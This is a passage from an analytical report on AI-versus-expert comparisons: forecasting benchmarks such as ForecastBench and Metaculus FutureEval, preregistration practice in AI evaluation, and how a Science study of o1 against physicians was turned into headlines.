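Good Judgment was right that the price matters a great deal. Having the price raised the benchmark's own models from barely better than guessing to a respectable score, though they would have scored higher by copying it. But copying can't explain Cassi's score, even if its system looked up a fresh price at the last moment. Cassi's system may still have started from the price and adjusted it, which the superforecasters could also do.

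Beating the market could also be luck. Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat it. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had named them weeks earlier.

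This argument works better for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human baseline from the start. The institute chose Cassi's system because it ranked first on market questions, and that ranking used much of the data that Dominus later tested. The system was therefore chosen after the results, even if not by Dominus, so the value of 0.004 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

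Cassi's system and the superforecasters performed about equally well. Their adjusted scores, −0.0220 and −0.0173, differ by roughly 0.4 standard errors, judging by the intervals Dominus gives. The superforecasters' score includes only 57 resolved market questions, which together count as much in the overall ranking as their 521 dataset questions.

Dominus also checked whether giving AI and people different questions had distorted the result. Forecasters tend to gain most on the market when its price is near 50%, so an unusual mix of questions could help or hurt a forecaster's score. Correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. That weakens the objection about different questions, but it can't show how today's superforecasters would do on today's questions.

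The Brier Index preserves the ranking of forecasters on a given day, but comparing scores from different dates can mislead. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The market's average error *C* had risen by 37%, which lowered everyone's index. Cassi scored 76.6 in August, so comparing that with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that people were still ahead.

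The index also makes gaps look smaller. The April scores are 4.5 points apart, but Good Judgment converted them back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, which makes the AI's error about 50% larger. Both descriptions are correct, and Good Judgment emphasised the second.

### Metaculus professionals against bots

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. A team of its "Pros", forecasters it selects for their records on the site, answers the same live questions as a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

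| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the −0.26 score with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, from which the interval in the table is calculated.

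The apparent decline in early 2025 may reflect a change in the questions rather than worse bots. Wilson and Bash report that the first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and that Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice ones in the third. The later improvement is harder to dismiss, because the question types stayed the same while the score rose by almost 19 points, or nearly four standard errors, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Easier questions might account for some of that rise, since two teams that are both nearly certain will have similar scores.

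The design addresses several complaints about ForecastBench. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pro and bot teams forecast the same 99 questions in spring. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots saw none of the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose its ten bots by their results on 198 other questions, so it could not pick bots that happened to do well against the Pros. Metaculus also sells the services of its Pros, so it had no commercial reason to want the gap to vanish.

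The choice of bots affects the result as much as the choice of people. In summer 2026, the ten selected bots scored −0.26 as a team, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The −0.26 is the right figure for a client who can identify good bots in advance, while the −12.08 shows the risk of picking a bot at random.

Individual rankings favor people more than the team scores do. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. If all 284 forecasters had been equally good, the ten Pros would have taken about a third of one top-ten place on average, so a typical Pro is clearly better than a typical bot. But in spring, when the two teams were only 1.25 points apart, Pros had held nine of the top ten places.

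A plausible explanation is that bots gain more from being combined. They work separately, so their errors can partly cancel out. The Pros have already seen one another's forecasts, so their individual scores include some of the benefit of teamwork and pooling adds less. Someone choosing a single forecaster for a question might therefore still prefer a Pro, but someone who can combine ten would have no clear reason to prefer people.

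Good Judgment doesn't accept the Pros as a substitute for its own forecasters. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, writes that superforecasting is a specific team process and invites AI companies to a contest on shared questions. In July, however, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros led "by a large margin". Metaculus's *FutureEval* still included that statement that month, but the wording covered the four seasons up to mid-2025. The spring forecasts that nearly erased the lead were complete by July, but Metaculus didn't publish that result until 2 September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

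### One bot, 37th twice

The Metaculus Cup is a contest that anyone can enter, with about fifty questions a season. In summer 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th out of 551, in the top 7%. Among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, it also finished 37th, which put it in the bottom third.

Both descriptions use the same scores. Cup points add up over the season, so people who answer only a few questions rarely reach the top. All 36 entrants ahead of the bot were among the most active. The other 500 entrants were not serious competition, but counting them made the bot's rank look impressive. Similar bots ranked 23rd of 539 entrants in the autumn and 33rd of 1,130 the following spring. Among the most active entrants, they ranked 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54.

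Specialised systems did much better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the post that set off the dispute in July 2026, reported that humans finished first and second in the Spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen finished third. It called the contest a statistical dead heat. When the post appeared, only two of the top ten humans from the spring Cup were in the top ten of the summer Cup.

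*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was first in the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that bots equal human forecasters. Winning a contest with about fifty questions and more than a thousand entrants takes luck as well as skill. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

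### Sorting the disagreements

The disputes come down to four differences between the comparisons, and only some of them still matter at the end of 2026.

| What differs | Result favourable to AI | Result favourable to people |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Phan and colleagues' bot leads the crowd on accuracy | The crowd leads on the unadjusted Brier score |
| Human baseline | Models beat the Metaculus crowd in Lu's study | Experts beat the same models |
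| Question set | One DeepMind model leads on dataset questions in April 2026 | Superforecasters lead on market questions that month |
| Sample size | Four DeepMind models lead on dataset questions in March 2026 | Three of them fall behind as more questions resolve |

The scoring rule determined the result in 2024 because the scores were so close. ForecastBench and FutureEval both use proper scoring rules, and both now put the best AI systems about level with people, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the bots gave 1% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 10%, the bots would lose 230 points on that question under Metaculus's rule. Over 99 questions, that would lower their average by 2.3 points, more than their whole deficit in spring. Under the Brier score, the same mistake would raise their average error by less than 0.002.

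Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of human baseline. AI first passed the median member of the public, then roughly matched the Metaculus crowd, and has now reached the level of superforecasters working mainly alone and Pros working together. The strongest human group not yet tested against current AI on the same questions is a full team of Good Judgment's superforecasters with time to revise their forecasts.

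How AI compares with superforecasters now depends less on the question set on ForecastBench, where AI matched them on dataset questions in May 2026 and on market questions less than two months later. The choice of questions could still matter a lot elsewhere. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions in which superforecasters beat the market and an AI system did not. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 100% improves on one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score for that question. The Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so such a test gives little evidence about forecasting in general.

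Sample size limits every claim about who is ahead now. The spring FutureEval result makes a Pro lead of more than 5 points unlikely, but neither the spring nor the summer result can distinguish a small human lead from a small AI lead. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need more than 300 shared questions to have a good chance of showing that the two teams are within 3 points of each other.

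### How fast the gap closed

The speed of the change doesn't depend on any one of these choices. Metaculus reported that ten Pros beat the ten best bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (p = 0.00001). Within a year the lead had shrunk to about 1 point. On ForecastBench, superforecasters led clearly on market questions in April 2026, and Cassi's system passed them on 29 June. The two projects use different questions, scoring rules and human experts, and one has a frozen human baseline while the other recruits people every season, so a fault in either could not easily produce the same trend in both.

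AI also improved faster than expected. The institute's central projection for parity was November 2026. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, published that May, Metaculus extended the trend for simple bots and expected them to overtake its Pros around June 2027. The specialised bots matched the Pros before that review appeared, although Metaculus had not yet analysed the results. De Neufville, who had written in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, had changed his mind by August.

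It is less certain that AI has moved ahead. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The claim that they equal top humans is well supported for the best specialised systems. The claim that they beat them rests on ForecastBench differences well within chance and on high places in the Metaculus Cup. In the latest FutureEval season, the Pros were still ahead, but by a margin too small to mean anything. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results were not yet out in early December.

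## Preregistration and its alternatives in AI evaluation

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated plan of their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they have results. Readers can later use the plan to check which measure the researchers meant to use.

### What a registration fixes

Researchers usually file the plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommends the practice for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. It goes through AsPredicted's questions, which cover whether the team already has data, what it expects to find, how it will measure the main outcome, which groups it will compare, which tests it will run, which observations it will discard and how many it will collect. The last question matters because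 a team that can stop collecting data at any time may stop when its favoured side happens to be ahead.

A team that preregisters an AI evaluation can still change its plan if it discloses the change, as in clinical trials. It can also report patterns it noticed along the way if it labels them exploratory.

Nobody has to approve an ordinary registration, so a team can register a bad plan. In a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins, so they can object to a poor measure while the team can still replace it. If they approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so the team doesn't need flattering results. However, the team has to wait for the review before it can start.

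### Clinical trials of AI

Medicine has the most demanding version of preregistration. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. In advance, they named one primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings), and set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the trial had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI.

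Counting the cancers detected would have been quicker, but a screening programme can raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers include the dangerous ones that screening missed, and to count them the researchers had to follow the women for about two years. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it can't show whether AI alone reads mammograms better than they do.

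Medical researchers also have reporting guidelines written for AI. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, CONSORT-AI trial results, DECIDE-AI early tests of decision-support systems, STARD-AI studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI prediction models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, point out that none of these applies to the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an existing model on a task. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for such studies. These guidelines make a study easier to judge, but a team can follow one fully and still have chosen its headline measure after seeing the results.

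### Attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration several times without making it normal practice. In December 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, held a workshop where authors submitted papers without results and reviewers judged only the argument and the experimental design. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers wanted to weaken the incentive to "beat the state of the art", which leads researchers to leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. Judging by their titles, most are about new methods and none compares AI with human experts. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced a second round for 2021 after requests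 to repeat the first.

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of NLP papers and found four that mentioned preregistration, two of which had been preregistered themselves. They drafted preregistration questions for several kinds of study, including which metric the researchers will use, which software implementation of it, and how they will train any human judges. *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that AI venues still did not require preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether developers publicly registered a test's design before building the test.

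Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied to van Miltenburg and colleagues in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One of them argues that preregistration could make matters worse, because researchers who have publicly predicted a result may become more attached to it and try harder to get it from the data. This is possible, but Søgaard and colleagues offer no evidence that it happens.

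They propose requiring registration only when a study tests a hypothesis and mistakes could do serious harm, as with medical or legal decision support. They think other researchers can correct false results quickly and easily in other cases. This rule would require registration for a study testing whether AI diagnoses patients better than doctors, but not for a comparison of two ways to classify social media posts by topic.

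*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why a preregistration needs to specify the metric. With the same data and model, researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Few posts reach ten, so always answering "no" would also be highly accurate. A researcher who tried both versions might publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

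One proposed remedy is a two-part form. Before training a model, researchers state the question, the outcome, the data, the measure and what they will compare the model with. After training but before opening the test data, they record the finished model, say whether anyone has already seen the test data, and declare any changes to the first part. This lets them experiment freely during training without adjusting the goal to fit the final score.

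Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to choose one option instead of listing the ones they might try. Some named a standard measure without saying how they would average it across categories, which can change the score. When Hofman and colleagues asked what they would do if the final score was disappointing, half described steps that required going back to the test data. Five of the six saw benefits in the method. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether the form reduces false wins, but it shows how easily people leave choices open when they think they have made a plan.

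### Registering experiments with AI agents

Experiments on AI involve choices that experiments on people don't. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists more than two dozen of them and proposes a registration template. The examples below are the most relevant to comparisons with human experts.

| Choice | How it can follow the results | What to register |
|---|---|---|
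| Model | Switching model or version after a first look | Exact version and date of access |
| Prompt | Rewording until the expected result appears | The full text, word for word |
| Sampling | Adjusting randomness or the computing budget | All settings and limits |
| Retries | Rerunning failed or refused answers when it helps | The number of retries and what happens afterwards |
| Parsing | Changing how software turns a reply into an answer | Rules for valid and invalid replies |
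| Measure | Trying accuracy, win rate and Elo, then reporting the best | The primary outcome, the test and the decision rule |

Teams filling in the template also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts is ordinary development work, but readers should know about it, since the team may have kept the fifteenth only because it gave the expected answer.

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, an irrelevant number's pull on a later estimate. The experiment had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. This range probably exaggerates researchers' freedom in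 practice, since each version used a single question and most studies would average over several. Some of the spread may also be real differences between models. Even so, a researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the evidence for registration alone is mixed. One of the cited studies, by van den Akker and colleagues, found no such difference between preregistered psychology studies and similar ones that were not preregistered. The difference is clearer for registered reports, which have positive results much less often than ordinary papers. This suggests that early review and a promise to publish may matter more than registration itself.

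### Whether registered studies kept to their plans

Preregistration may not cover a study's most important comparison. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) preregistered its experiment with human writers but not its simulations with language models. The researchers label the simulations exploratory, even though half of the title's claim is based on them.

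The researchers had also registered three measures of how varied a group's writing is, without naming one as primary. They later chose one because earlier work had used it, and put the other two in an appendix. For individual creativity, they relied on human ratings instead of automated scores because AI scorers ranked the writing inconsistently and favoured text written by AI. Both reasons are sensible, and the second would probably have persuaded even someone who hoped the AI would win, but the registered plan had left the choice of headline measure open.

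*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) tests how well a computer model predicts people's judgements. The researchers had planned to use the probability the model gave each individual answer as their primary measure and its correlation with people's average answers as their secondary one, but they swapped the two. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the correlation can make a model look more impressive. The researchers list the swap first among their deviations from the plan.

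Some departures from a registered plan directly affect the result. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in AI medical advice, was to exclude empty answers, but the researchers gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4 for omission. They report that under the registered analysis, the first hypothesis held for only five of six models, and GPT-5.2 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The change is defensible because an empty answer omits everything, and readers can see what difference it made.

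Other teams skipped a planned step or started before their registration was final. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), the plan called for a complete regrading if agreement between human and AI graders fell below 0.60 on a standard scale. Agreement was 0.23, but the team kept the original grades and reported the failure as a serious limitation. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), one system began producing answers before the registration was final, and the researchers concede that this weakens their claim to have planned the study in advance. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) handles a similar overlap better, because the team disclosed in the registration itself that three training runs came before it and ten after.

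The researchers disclosed all of these departures, so these cases can't show how often others hide theirs. Most of the studies also tested AI systems without comparing them with experts. But because the studies were registered, a reader can identify each change and decide whether it matters, which is impossible for most of the comparisons in earlier sections.

### Objections

AI models change quickly, so a slow study may test a model that nobody uses any more. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the median paper tests a model 10.45 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that give a test date and have a scored model, the median gap is only 3.52 points, so much of the lag may depend on how they estimated missing dates. Filling in a preregistration form adds little delay.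 Delay is a much stronger objection to registered reports, since reviewers may take months.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their prompts on current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the real test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

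They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be half the time. Whenever one of 11 setups produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether the next model repeated it. The effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second. In a preregistered follow-up with a newly released model, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

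The result on food diaries is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues used 100 pairs of days and counted 53% as a false effect. In 100 coin tosses, heads would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so 69% of such "effects" would fall below 53% on a repeat even if nobody had tuned anything. The method still protects against lucky results, but a fresh set of diaries might have done so almost as well. The method also doesn't suit a company testing one particular product.

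A second objection is that researchers in this field learn by exploring. Gelman and Loken, who described the forking-paths problem, say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, likewise consider strict preregistration impractical for developing models. This is a good reason not to register everything, but a comparison between a finished AI system and doctors comes at the end of development, and by then the team should know what it wants to measure.

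A more serious difficulty is that a team can cheaply run a model on a public benchmark, see the scores and register its plan the next day. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search secretly for a favorable result and makes a public commitment more valuable. That is true for honest researchers who might otherwise fool themselves, but a time stamp can't stop a team from lying about whether it already had results.

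Preregistration suits comparisons with experts because the human answers are expensive and slow to collect. A plan filed before the first expert starts work is credible even if the AI's answers already exist. However, a team that knows its AI is strong on specificity and weak on sensitivity can still register specificity as its metric, so the plan should include any AI results the team has already seen.

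Vague plans are easier to fix. A simple test is to give an outsider the plan and some made-up data. If the outsider can't calculate the headline number without asking a question, the plan is still too vague.

Finally, a preregistered measure can be a poor guide to success in practice, as Hofman and colleagues acknowledge. If the creativity researchers had committed to AI scoring alone, following the plan would have produced a biased result. A team that discovers such a problem should report both the registered measure and the better one, and explain why it prefers the second. A reviewer might also have caught the mistake earlier, which is the best argument for registered reports in medicine, where a wrong measure can do the most harm.

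### Alternatives

Preregistration is one of several ways to limit the choice of measure, and each leaves something open.

| Approach | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Unnoticed changes of measure | Poor or vague plans | Planning time |
| Registered report | Unnoticed changes and unpublished disappointments | Mistakes that reviewers also miss | Months of delay |
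| Reporting every measure | Hidden unfavourable results | Which measure carries the headline | A longer paper |
| Multiverse analysis | Claims that depend on one lucky analysis | Which analyses to include | Computing and a messy answer |
| Claiming only dominance | Disputes over the measures tested | Measures that nobody tested | Often no verdict |
| Fresh held-out tasks | Memorised answers and tuning to the test | The choice of measure | New tasks and new expert answers |
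| Measures set by an outside evaluator | Developers choosing their own measure | The evaluator's own interests | Access and money |
| Joint study by opponents | Losers rejecting the rules afterwards | Assumptions both sides share | Slow negotiation |

Reporting every measure offers the most benefit for the effort. The numbers usually exist already, and once readers have the full table, it no longer matters whether researchers chose the headline metric before or after seeing the results. Many people will see only the headline, though, so this works better for specialists than for the public.

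A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of the calculation. One well-known study reported that hurricanes with female names killed more people than those with male names. When Muñoz and Young ran thousands of plausible models on the same data, the original estimate was an extreme outlier. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend the method for machine learning and point out that a preregistered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses.

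The share of versions that favour AI shouldn't decide the winner, however, because anyone can raise a side's share by adding near-copies of the measures it wins, like the two in the 20-case example that counted the same false alarms. A multiverse is more useful for finding which choices change the winner. In Kim and colleagues' peer-review data, the deciding choice was how to treat minor remarks and mistakes, which depends on what editors want and can't be settled by more calculation.

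McDermott and colleagues suggest regularly releasing new medical data and changing which cases form the official test, because researchers who reuse one dataset gradually fit their models to it. They found that only about 19% of the papers they examined on machine learning for health used more than one dataset. New cases protect against both this gradual fitting and models that have memorized the answers. But a team that tests its AI on 500 new patients can still decide after seeing the results whether to report accuracy or detection.

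An outside evaluator can deal with both problems by keeping the answers secret and scoring everyone with the same rule. Many machine-learning competitions work this way, and Metaculus does something similar for forecasts. The evaluator has to be independent of both the experts and the developers.

Opponents can also design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. For example, before seeing any results, an AI company and a radiologists' association would agree on the cases, the readers, the measure and what each would accept as a defeat. The contest that Good Judgment has proposed to AI companies could take this form. Agreeing on the design in advance would make the result much harder for the losing side to dismiss, but a side that headlines already describe as the winner has little reason to take part.

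### A sample registration

In this invented study, a hospital group wants to know whether an AI system recognises breast cancer on mammograms as well as radiologists do. Each row fixes a choice that the team could otherwise make after seeing the results.

| Choice | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Version 4.2 with default settings, one run per mammogram, no updates during the study |
| Cases | 1,500 mammograms from two hospitals that supplied no training data: 500 from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, 1,000 from women still free of cancer two years later |
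| Radiologists | 20 breast-screening specialists, drawn by lot from volunteers at other hospitals. The team replaces anyone who drops out without looking at their answers |
| Conditions | Both sides get the same images, including earlier mammograms. The radiologists have no time limit |
| Answers | Each radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AI gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100 |
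| Missing answers | The team reruns the AI once, then enters a score of 0. A radiologist's blank answer counts as no recall |
| Primary measure | For each radiologist, the team sets the AI's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then subtracts the radiologist's sensitivity from the AI's. The result is the average of the 20 differences |
| Verdict | The team calculates a 95% interval that allows for chance in both cases and radiologists. If it lies wholly above 0, the AI is "better". If not, but it lies wholly above −5 points, the AI is "at most 5 points worse". Otherwise the AI is "not shown to be as good" |
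| Other measures | Area under the curve, results at the manufacturer's threshold and reading time. The team reports all of them and puts none in the headline |
| Stopping | Nobody calculates a result until the last radiologist has finished |
| Earlier results | The team has tried the AI on 200 other mammograms and attaches the scores. An outside statistician holds the answers for the study's cases |

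The primary measure avoids the mistake of averaging the readers first. In the earlier example, the AI model beat the average of Readers A and B. On the measure registered here, it would be 12 points behind Reader A and 4 behind Reader B, so it would lose by an average of 8 points.

By choosing this measure, the hospital group has also decided to test how well each side tells sick women from healthy ones. The group would need a trial like the Swedish one to find out whether women would be better off if the hospitals used the AI.

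The study would require 30,000 readings, or 500 hours of radiologists' time at a minute each. Even that may not be enough to reliably detect a difference of 5 points, so the team should simulate the study with its pilot data before filing the plan and add cases if necessary. If version 5 of the AI comes out before the study ends, the team can run it on the same mammograms later and compare it with the radiologists' saved answers. To do so, the team must register the new comparison first, and the statistician must have kept the correct diagnoses secret.

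## From study to headline to policy

A hospital group can fix its measure before a study begins, but it can't control which result other people repeat. Journalists, companies, professional bodies and officials choose what to emphasise after the results are out, as they did repeatedly in 2026 with claims that AI is better than human doctors.

### Six experiments and one headline

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians. In five experiments, they gave written cases to o1-preview, a model from September 2024, and took the doctors' scores from earlier studies. In the sixth, the finished o1 and two doctors worked from the records of real emergency patients.

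| Task and measure | Cases | AI | Physicians | Clear AI lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles: correct diagnosis named | 101 | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| The same puzzles: right next test chosen | 136 | 87.5% | Not tested | No comparison |
| Training cases: perfect score for explaining the reasoning | 20, in four stages | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 | Yes |
| Training cases: share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed | 18 | 92% (median) | Not significantly different | No |
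| Treatment decisions: points on a checklist | 5 | 89% | 34% | Yes |
| Unpublished "landmark" cases: points for diagnosis | 6 | 97% | 74% | No (p = 0.055) |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | Less scattered | More scattered | On one case |
| Emergency patients: correct diagnosis listed at triage | 76 | 67% | 55% and 50% | Yes |

A "cannot-miss" diagnosis is one that could kill or seriously harm the patient if doctors overlook it. The AI showed no lead on this measure, which is important, but 18 cases are only weak evidence that the AI and the doctors are equally good. The AI was probably better on the landmark cases, with an estimated lead of 20 points (interval −0.4 to 41), but six cases were too few to be conclusive.

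The scoring of the emergency cases was fairly generous to both sides. Two physicians on the research team established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including later visits. They then graded each list of up to five possible diagnoses on a scale of 0 to 5, without knowing who had written it. A list scored 5 if it contained the exact diagnosis and 4 if it contained something very close. Both scores counted as correct, even if the diagnosis came last.

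At triage, when a nurse has recorded only basic information, o1 succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients and the two doctors with 42 and 38. At admission to a ward, o1 succeeded with 62 and the doctors with 60 and 53. o1's lead was significant at the first two of the three stages. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine who saw only the records, so the experiment didn't compare AI with emergency doctors examining their own patients.

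### What changed between the preprint and the journal

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had posted a first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in December 2024. They reported in the abstract that "no improvements were observed with probabilistic reasoning or triage differential diagnosis". A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the triage result was the one on cannot-miss diagnoses.

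The published title no longer includes the word "superhuman", but the abstract became bolder, stating that "in all experiments, the LLM outperformed physician baselines". It still doesn't mention the results without a clear improvement, which appear only in the results section and the last of the listed limitations.

The two abstracts don't quite contradict each other. The earlier one was partly about improvement over GPT-4, an older model, and the preprint's discussion already described the AI as better than people at estimating probabilities. "In all experiments" is true if the AI only has to be ahead on one outcome per experiment, by any margin, but false if it needs a significant lead on every outcome. The preprint named primary outcomes for four of its experiments, but it had no single measure of whether AI reasons better than physicians overall.

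The experiment on emergency patients, by contrast, became more prominent. The preprint described it in the methods and a chart, with 79 patients, but left it out of the abstract and the written results. The version in *Science* had 76 patients and featured the experiment prominently in the abstract. Real hospital records are a more realistic test than teaching cases, which is a good reason to feature the experiment regardless of who won.

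News outlets also chose the emergency result. NPR's story *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, carried by Michigan Public, opened with a patient whose worsening symptoms the AI had linked to a history of lupus. The press release went further, stating that AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called that sentence too optimistic because the AI had given second opinions from text and had not managed patients. Brodeur and colleagues themselves wrote that emergency decisions often depend more on where to send patients and what to do immediately than on diagnostic accuracy. One of them, Raj Manrai, told NPR that nobody on the team thought the findings supported replacing doctors.

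The 89% against 34% for treatment decisions was also widely quoted. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the checklist rewards long answers. One question offers 19 points across 22 items and doesn't penalize ordering useless tests. A CT scan earns the same single point as asking whether the patient can afford food. The preprint had also acknowledged that the AI's wordiness might have raised its scores.

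Wordiness probably explains some but not all of the 55-point gap, because GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same checklist and chatbots rarely write too little. It is an even weaker explanation for the emergency result, where nobody could list more than five diagnoses. allenlimd is also wrong that the earlier physicians saw different cases from the AI, and that the 67% at triage means the AI put the correct diagnosis first.

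The opposite headline also appeared that month. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarised a study of 21 language models that did relatively well on final diagnoses but poorly on differential diagnosis, and concluded that the models were not reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### The case for AI without doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argued that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors working with or without it in the "cognitive" parts of medicine, such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing treatment. They expected such systems to be ready for some real medical work by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies behind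 the argument.

| Study | Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaints | 97% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, complex published cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% of 377 | 16% of 302 |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 difficult cases | Correct diagnosis within a budget | About four times as often | No books, internet or colleagues |
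| Voice assistant for people with diabetes | Median time to the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Only the diabetes study was a randomised trial with real patients, and it tested a narrow task with a clear target. The other three used actors or written cases. The AI's advantage in the Microsoft comparison nearly halved in the version published two months later, in which doctors could look things up.

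Separate research supports the claim about doctors who use AI. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better on their own, but produced worse results than AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage for human-AI teams over AI alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how a doctor can make a good AI worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The doctor corrects a share *f* of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *b* of its correct answers. Together they are right in

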